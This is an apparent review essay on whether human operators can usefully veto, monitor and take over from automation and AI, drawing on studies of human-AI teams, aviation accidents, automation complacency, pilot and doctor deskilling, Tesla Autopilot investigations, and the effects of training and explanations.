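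The 0.64 is of limited use to a designer deciding whether to add a veto, because the alternative is the machine alone. Which party performed better alone matters more. Adding a person to a better-performing AI made performance worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54), whereas the combination beat both when people were better, with a g of 0.46 over the people alone.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. People changed the AI's right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes, for a net loss of about four correct answers per hundred reviews. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people were 81 per cent accurate and the two together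 reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

The better of the two is a demanding standard, because a designer may not know beforehand which one that will be. The pooled results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that giving a person the final say can only make a system safer.

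These results are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in emergencies than to its size. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online, and few had training like an airline pilot's. An AI that is wrong 27 per cent of the time also gives people plenty of practice at doubting it, while a pilot may never see a particular protection misfire in a whole career. Measures such as accuracy also count every mistake equally, so a veto that slightly lowered accuracy could still save lives if it stopped the few errors that would have been catastrophic.

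Later work has qualified the average and, in one case, repeated it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so older systems or experimental designs may partly explain the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) suggests that part of the loss may come from how researchers usually study human–AI combinations. It re-analysed the same studies to test whether telling people how their decisions had turned out makes a difference. Operators in emergencies get this feedback too rarely to learn from it, and sometimes too late, but instructors can provide it in a simulator.

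The original researchers repeated their review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Among the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have missed studies or extracted the wrong numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which are much more like stall protection than a chatbot is. The result makes it less likely that better AI has removed the problem, but it adds little evidence about cockpits.

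Professionals can make either kind of mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally roughly 80 per cent, but it fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In the veto calculation, these radiologists had a d of at most 0.45. The same review cites evidence that people also discount AI advice when it is right, which would raise f.

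A radiologist usually has more time than a pilot in an emergency, so a pilot equally inclined to follow the machine might do even worse. But a pilot can often feel the aircraft diving, while a radiologist gets no such warning that a label on a scan is wrong. The experiment's results apply better to operators who depend entirely on a screen, as Patriot crews did.

Accident reports describe professionals overriding machines under real pressure. The Three Mile Island operators were wrong to cut back the cooling, and the Lufthansa crew near Bilbao were right to disable the stall protection. We cannot estimate d and f from such cases, because investigators seldom record the many occasions when an operator rightly left the machine alone or corrected it without incident.

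People may add more when they do a separate part of the task than when they check the machine's answer. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and the tasks people chose to divide may have been easier to do well together.

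### Authority that changes with the situation

An average q can hide large differences between situations. A machine that is wrong one time in a hundred overall may be almost perfect in normal conditions and wrong half the time when ice covers its sensors. A permanent veto lets the operator override the machine in both situations, and a permanent hard limit prevents him from doing so in either. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that final authority should instead pass between human and machine as circumstances change, an arrangement he calls *situation-adaptive autonomy*.

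His main example is an engine failure during take-off. The crew can either stop on the runway or climb away on the remaining power. The standard rule depends on V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can still begin to stop. The pilot should reject the take-off below V1 and continue at or above it.

The rule is simple, but the pilot first has to decide whether the engine has really failed. He has time to do this only when the plane is far below V1. An airliner at 140 knots covers about 236 feet of runway every second, so a pilot who hesitates and then brakes may run off the end.

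Inagaki analysed this decision mathematically and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make it. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because he cannot tell whether the engine is faulty. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. Inagaki calls this a proof, but how well it applies to real cockpits depends on how well his model describes pilots, particularly how often they hesitate.

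Airlines don't necessarily have to take the decision to continue or abort a takeoff away from the pilot. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure and found it more effective than a conventional display. A pilot who sees this message has less to work out in the last second or two, but can still make the wrong decision.

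Inagaki also considers actions that are too urgent for a veto but might surprise the operator. Thomas Sheridan had earlier arranged automation on a ten-level scale. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives him a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs him. Inagaki and two colleagues added level 6.5, at which the machine tells the operator what it is about to do and does it immediately. He can't veto the action, but he knows why the machine is moving.

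The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows where this might help. When a ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot promptly pulled up and applied full thrust. But he had extended the speedbrakes, panels that slow an aircraft, and did not notice that they were still out. Inagaki says that retracting them automatically could have prevented the crash. He can hardly imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speedbrakes together, so q would be very low. He would let the machine act without a command if the operator had approved such emergency actions beforehand.

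Shifting authority between the operator and the machine can itself create confusion. An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew which mode it was in but did not cancel it correctly, and he kept trying to descend. The autopilot countered his inputs by moving the stabiliser to raise the nose, until the aircraft stalled. Either the pilot or the autopilot might have flown the aircraft safely alone. For situation-adaptive autonomy to work, the operator and the machine need the same information about who is in control, and the one without authority must stop making control inputs.

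Inagaki acknowledges that a badly chosen level of automation can surprise operators and that no single scheme suits every vehicle. A human veto that is reasonable in an airliner may be useless in a car, where the driver has much less training and may have less time to respond. An airliner's collision-avoidance system typically gives its crew 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, while a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact.

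His scheme is easiest to apply when designers can define the event that should transfer authority, such as an engine failure near V1. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, offers a more general guide for when they can't. She classifies tasks by the thinking they require and asks how uncertain the situation is and how reliably sensors can detect what matters.

*Skills*, such as holding an altitude, are the simplest level, in which someone continually corrects any difference from the intended state. *Rules*, such as following the procedure for an engine warning, come next, followed by *knowledge*, such as deciding whether to land on a river or try for an airport. *Expertise* is the ability to use that knowledge in very different conditions. Cummings would count a pilot who has handled many failures as more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without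 any.

Skills are the best candidates for automation, but only if the sensors are good. Self-driving mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have to add variation to stop them wearing ruts in the road. Surgeons still guided surgical robots directly when Cummings wrote, because the sensors were not reliable enough for the robots to control the operation. Rules are also suitable for automation if the computer can tell which rule applies. Cummings said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) that people must be in the loop when uncertainty is likely. She showed how a few pieces of tape could make a computer-vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

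Some of her examples may have dated as computer vision has improved, but the principle does not depend on them. A more serious difficulty is that uncertainty affects people too. It raises q, which favours a veto, but it can also lower d and raise f. Ice in the speed probes of Air France 447 both made the computers unreliable and confused the pilots. Cummings accepts that the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. Her rule therefore gives people authority in uncertain situations only if they are prepared for them, but an operator who mostly watches a reliable machine gets little practice.

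Another approach is to let software choose between the pilot's commands and the automatic ones. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, treat the original MCAS as always giving the machine priority, and argue that always giving the pilot priority leaves the aircraft equally dependent on one party being right. They designed an *arbiter*, a program that makes the choice according to the situation, and tested it in simulations with faulty sensors and with pilot errors. But the arbiter also needs data to tell who is wrong, and a pilot may find it hard to predict whose command will take effect. Since the arbiter makes the final decision, this is a more flexible form of machine control.

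*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* and *Flip-Team* (both Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) try to calculate when control should pass between a person and a machine that share a goal. Only one is in charge at a time. Suppose the machine is in charge and a human takeover would avoid a future loss of B. Trying to take over imposes a penalty of h on the person, which represents attention and the risk of the transfer. In *Flip-Team*, p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, while in the other paper it is the likelihood that the person actually intervenes.

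The attempt is worthwhile when p·B is greater than h. If the machine cooperates, the takeover is certain, but the handover subtracts a further amount, a, from the benefit. Trying to override is better than the agreed handover only when (1 − p)·B is less than a. Both conditions can hold only if p is at least h/(h + a). For example, if h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p must be at least 0.6. Below that, a designer should not count on the person to intervene unprompted, and should alert them or make taking over easier.

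However, the published rule leaves the machine in charge whenever B is less than h/p, even when an agreed handover would be better. With the same costs and a p of 0.3, h/p is 1, so at a B of 0.8 the machine stays in charge, although a handover costing 0.5 would save 0.8.

The tests so far are modest. In a simulation of a small drone changing altitude, switching control by the model's rule produced a cost 6 per cent lower than leaving the simulated human in control throughout and 11 per cent lower than leaving the machine in control. The reductions stated in the paper's conclusion, 35 and 47 per cent, do not match its results table. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the rule reduced the worst-case cost by about 19 per cent compared with the machine alone, but by only about 1 per cent compared with the human alone.

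The drone simulation also included a simpler rule that gave control to the human whenever the error grew too large and took it back when the error shrank. This did worse than never switching, partly because the rule didn't account for the cost of each transfer or the chance that the human would not respond. Real systems that hand over control when they run into trouble could have the same weakness. But both papers assume that the costs and p are known, and neither tested its rule with a real person at the controls.

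## Whether people can monitor automation and take over in time

Operators can take over successfully only if they notice that the automation has failed, understand what is wrong and still have the skill to correct it. With a hypothetical 80 per cent success rate at each step, they would rescue the system in only about half of all failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Researchers have studied each step separately.

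### Noticing a failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop noticing automation's failures when it performs consistently. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

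Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Four gauges produced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates. Participants had ten seconds to respond to each malfunction the system missed.

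The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block onwards, the group with alternating reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed, and its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automatic detection off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but never caught up.

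Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or 9. This might mean that predictability makes people complacent even when the automation is plainly unreliable. But each constant rate had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Even the better system failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than the automation in an airliner.

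The researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants missed some of the malfunctions because they were reasonably looking elsewhere. In the 1993 study, people who only had to monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore visible, and participants with other tasks missed them because their attention was divided. The monitors' success doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim that visual attention fades after about half an hour, because the sessions lasted only 30 minutes.

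*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, similarly found that drivers' awareness of the traffic deteriorated when they used automation while doing something else. An automated car makes other tasks more tempting, so drivers may take them up by choice.

### Understanding what has happened

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, until the program failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the task kept more of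 their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working out the answer to passively processing it.

A later paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared several levels of computer help on the same task. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could stick or leak and sensors could fail. One group diagnosed and repaired the faults unaided. A second group received a diagnosis from the computer, and a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the fourth group, the computer carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed its plan.

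The students did better and reported less workload with the computer's help. When the help stopped, those who had used the most automated version had trouble returning to manual control. Students also tended to check the aid's diagnoses too little, regardless of how much the aid did.

The amount of help in such experiments is called the *degree of automation*. Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree is higher if the machine takes on a later stage in this sequence or does more of the work within a stage. Degrees rank systems without measuring how much they differ, so nobody can say that a machine that carries out a repair is twice as automated as one that only diagnoses the fault.

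*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers concluded that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

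Few of the original papers stated how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used rankings. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, with ties where a difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The averages were:

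| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence that automation helps with routine work is stronger than the evidence that it does harm when it fails. Of the nine experiments that tested manual performance after a breakdown, only five found that it fell as automation increased. Tau measures how consistently performance falls, not how far, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether the loss would be trivial or disastrous. The participants were students in all but a few of the experiments.

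The pattern was steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse a situation with machines that also choose what to do, with a tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about where automation becomes dangerous.

Advice on what to do can also be riskier than a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One computer aid identified the type of icing, while another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This harm was greater with the aid that recommended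 a response. Physical sensations may therefore protect pilots from automation bias less than one would hope.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten levels of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate moving targets before they reached the centre of a screen. In some trials the automation stopped three times, for a minute each time, and the students had to work by hand. Overall, they dealt with the most targets when they planned the work and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped generate the plans.

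This is a good argument for that division of labour, at least in a fast task with many targets. The 2014 meta-analysis found no generally safe middle level of automation, since each increase seemed to bring some additional risk. But it still recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a return to manual control would be critical.

### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

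Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, their situation awareness rose, and their performance after a failure did not get significantly worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so simple laboratory tasks cannot be used to predict performance in a control room.

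Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid may well help a crew to deal with a broken valve. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. The operators' ratings of their own experience did fit the lumberjack effect.

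The experiment also had only eight crews, so a real loss of performance might not have reached statistical significance. Each crew went through four scenarios, all involving a valve stuck open, so the fault was probably not much of a surprise after the first.

These objections weaken the challenge, but Wickens and colleagues concede that nobody has settled whether the effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces. Accidents such as Air France 447 show that professionals can lose their grasp of a situation when automation hands over control, but they don't show that this happens more often as the degree of automation rises.

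### Keeping the skill to act

An operator who notices and understands a failure may still be out of practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots used, introduced failures and graded their flying.

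The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that people tend to keep well-learned hand-eye skills, like riding a bike, while cognitive skills require stopping to think.

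This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine control to fade especially quickly. But the study measured its 16 pilots at only one point in time, so it cannot show how good each of them used to be. All of them had also learned to fly by hand, so the results do not show whether she was right to worry about a later generation that never gets much manual practice.

Another simulator study, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), found that practice and training also had a significant effect on how well pilots handled the aircraft. It recorded 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of recent practice and training as they flew a 45-minute approach and landing from basic instrument readings. The two studies are compatible if most pilots remain competent but those who practise more fly more precisely.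 That precision may decide the outcome near the ground or close to a stall.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied real colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after.

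Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' exposure to AI may have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though the researchers adjusted for some differences such as age and sex. The doctors were also busier, as the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to nearly 1,400. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Comparing them with doctors who never used AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

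Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practised on thousands of patients. They may instead have become less thorough because they were used to the computer's prompts. If so, they could perhaps recover quickly, but a patient examined on a day without AI would still get a less thorough examination.

### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. For years the car checked this mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, and Tesla later also began using a cabin camera.

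In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the area between a motorway and an exit ramp. It sped up and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour, killing the driver. The NTSB found that he hadn't braked or steered away, and that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. He had earlier told relatives that the car had veered towards the barrier at the same spot, but knowing this couldn't help him if he wasn't watching the road.

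The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Most of the drivers either did not try to avoid the collision or tried too late.

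NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could switch on in so many places. The crash counts support the claim that some drivers were not watching, but they do not show how often this happens or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving, because they leave out the trips on which drivers intervened in time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on driver-assistance systems in general as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

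In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering off the motorway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

Early evidence raised doubts about whether the update was enough. Consumer Reports tested an updated car and found that a driver could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into the recall, after learning of 20 crashes involving updated cars. The agency also noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could reverse it. But 20 crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed. Judging that would require comparing crash rates per mile driven on Autopilot before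 and after the update.

Drivers may also adapt to the warnings. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, lent a Tesla to 14 people for a month each. Over roughly 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received more than 3,800 attention reminders. As they learned how the reminders worked, they did more non-driving activities around the time of each one and responded just long enough to clear it. The study shows that drivers can meet the car's attention requirements without being very attentive, but it does not test the new software because the researchers collected the data before the recall.

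### How long drivers need

Most drivers who were ready could have taken over in the five or ten seconds available in some of the Autopilot crashes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 280 feet in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that required looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and if they had already practised a takeover.

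The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin, because many drivers are slower. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took back control in a simulator without any emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26 seconds. Nothing forced them to hurry, so the slowest drivers may have been able to react faster. But the range suggests how long some people may want in order to feel ready.

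Takeover time also usually measures how long drivers take to grip the wheel, brake or steer, which they can do before they know what is happening. In one simulator experiment, drivers received a warning either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. They took control within a couple of seconds either way, but those given five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, so the extra two seconds improved the takeover.

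All of these studies measured responses to a request to take over. If the car does not detect its own mistake, it makes no request, and the driver has to notice the problem unprompted. This happened in Mountain View, and Mole and colleagues studied the same situation by making automated steering fail silently.

### Would monitoring, manual practice or earlier warnings solve the problem?

Cameras that track a driver's eyes are harder to fool than sensors in the steering wheel. They address the most obvious cause of missed failures, a driver looking somewhere else. Parasuraman's results give some reason for optimism, since people with no other task caught the failures.

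Drivers can look at a hazard and still not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the automated car drove towards a stationary car or a large bag without braking, and 21 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits to some drivers beforehand did not prevent the crashes. Many of the drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

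Manzey and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which people look at information that contradicts an automated aid without taking it in. Attention monitoring is still worth having, because a driver looking at the road has a better chance than one looking at a phone. But a camera can only confirm where a driver is looking. Although most drivers on the test track avoided the obstacle, a 28 per cent failure rate would be alarming for a safety system.

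Periodic manual control has some experimental support. In another part of the 1992 report, 18 people performed three tasks by hand, had one of them automated for ten minutes, then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times, with no lasting loss of performance on returning to manual control. This suggests that short periods of automation do little harm, though with only six people for each automated task, the experiment could have missed a modest loss. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues reported that ten minutes of manual control helped people detect later automation failures.

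Such interruptions are easier to arrange in a laboratory than on a motorway, where every transfer of control could lead to an error. It also matters which skills people practise. The pilots Casner studied kept their basic handling skills without much practice, so an airline that only asks its crews to fly a few approaches by hand may not exercise the skills they are losing. Crews may also need to practise navigating without the map display or working out for themselves which instrument has failed.

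Earlier warnings help most when the machine can predict that a person will need to take over, as when a car approaches the end of the motorway on which it can drive itself. International rules for cars that let the driver stop watching the road generally require at least ten seconds' notice of a planned handover, and the car must stop itself if the driver does not respond. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 1,000 feet in ten seconds. If it cannot recognise the need for a handover that far ahead and drive safely on its own over that distance, it still depends on a driver who is already watching.

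## What training and better displays have been shown to change

Some of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track had been briefed on the car's limits. Advocates of training can reply that a briefing is weak training, and that people need to practise handling failures or see the problem on a display. Researchers have tested both practice and displays, with mixed results.

### Experience, colleagues and warnings

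*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier research and found that both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Complacency occurred when other tasks competed with monitoring for people's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias occurred in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. On this evidence, an airline should not rely on experience, a second pilot or a reminder to cross-check to catch the machine's mistakes. The second pilot often looks at the same display as the first, and each may assume that the other has checked it.

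Experience seems to reduce the problem. When the suggestions in Dratsch's mammogram experiment were wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

Experience may also make people too sceptical of automation. In a simulated air-support mission, 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots chose between information from a human aid and from an AI aid. Both groups preferred the human when the two were equally reliable, and the preference was stronger among the operational pilots. This preference protects pilots from a faulty AI aid, but it also makes them less likely to use a reliable one.

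Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion was about preventing these errors, but training might still make them less common. Manzey had helped run experiments in which one kind of training reduced complacency.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Manzey's laboratory in Berlin ran an experiment with 24 people on the simulated life-support system described earlier, in which a computer aid detects and diagnoses faults. Some trainees saw the aid give false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they checked the system no more than the others did.

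In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm. They studied 23 engineering students, after excluding one who had not followed instructions. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected faults themselves. For the other half, the aid caught all ten.

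The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training. The students who had seen misses had also looked up more readings while the aid reported nothing wrong, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

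The difference had almost disappeared when the aid missed another fault later in the session. 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the trained group overlooked that fault. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure on the job what the trained group had learned in training. Training beforehand still matters in an airliner, where the first missed failure may cause an accident.

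Seeing missed alarms did not help students catch false diagnoses. At the end of the session, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, at almost the same rate in both groups. Most of them had not looked up all the readings they needed to check the diagnosis. One in five had looked up all of them and still followed the aid.

The two experiments suggest that trainees learn to distrust the function they have seen fail, but do not become more vigilant in general. If so, an instructor has to demonstrate a failure of each important function, and can demonstrate only failures that someone has anticipated. Both experiments were small and used a simulated system that participants had only just learned to operate. The difference between 80 and 18 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, but it is a poor estimate of what an airline could expect.

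Demonstrations of failure can also have too strong an effect. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with such an aid before it failed, and found that failures affected them more strongly than good experiences did. This helps instructors who have little time. But too many failures might lead operators to reject sound advice, and Bahner and colleagues did not measure how often their trained students rejected a correct diagnosis.

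### Unpredictable practice

Pilots also need to handle failures they have never been shown. Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether unpredictable practice helps by giving 20 airline pilots about half an hour in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type mostly unfamiliar to them. Every pilot flew 14 runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten knew which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and for them the researchers mixed up the failures and varied their timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected.

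The pilots then took off from an unfamiliar airport. One engine lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. At low speed, the uneven thrust of the engines can overpower the remaining controls, so the pilot has to land fast or with little power. Neither group had practised such a landing. Nine of the ten pilots whose training had been unpredictable landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

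The advantage did not clearly extend to an unrelated fault. In another test, the airspeed display falsely showed a gradual loss of speed. Pilots who identified the fault took an average of 118 seconds after unpredictable practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected no difference, because neither group had practised anything like it. Unpredictable practice therefore helped pilots apply a learned principle to a new situation, but there is no sign that it made them better at diagnosis in general.

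The results are less encouraging for automation than the landings suggest, because the engine and rudder failures were mechanical. The training made no clear difference when pilots faced a false airspeed reading, which was closer to what the crew of Air France 447 faced. The researchers also tested the pilots soon after the practice, so the study did not measure whether the benefit lasts for months.

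Airlines could easily overlook the value of this kind of practice. The unpredictable group took longer to identify failures during training because they had to work out what was wrong. An instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the predictable course, even though it was less effective.

### Showing what the machine is doing and explaining its answer

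A display can show the machine's state, such as its mode, its target or whether its sensors agree, or it can explain why the machine gave a particular answer. A satnav that displays "no signal" gives the driver a reason to stop relying on it. An explanation that the chosen road is quicker gives the driver a reason to follow the route, which may still be wrong.

Most recent experiments on explanations involve AI that gives on-screen advice to people who have time to think. Their results apply only indirectly to a cockpit, but they suggest that explanations tend to make people agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

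*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. People's decisions improved overall, but only because they followed more of the correct advice.

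In the veto calculation, explanations lowered f, the share of right answers that people reject, from about 0.30 to 0.25, but left d, the share of wrong answers that people reject, at about 0.4. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer, the overrides of people given explanations do more good than harm only when the AI is wrong more than about 40 per cent of the time. Without explanations, that threshold is only slightly higher, at about 43 per cent.

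The same researchers also showed people separate advice based on each type of data, instead of one combined answer. People correctly overrode the AI less often when they saw the separate advice, even though disagreement between the parts might be expected to alert them to a mistake. More detail about a machine's conclusions therefore doesn't always help people catch its mistakes.

Other experiments found that explanations could make people more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions for decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to be wrong too (partial eta squared = 0.086, a medium-sized effect by convention). Highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

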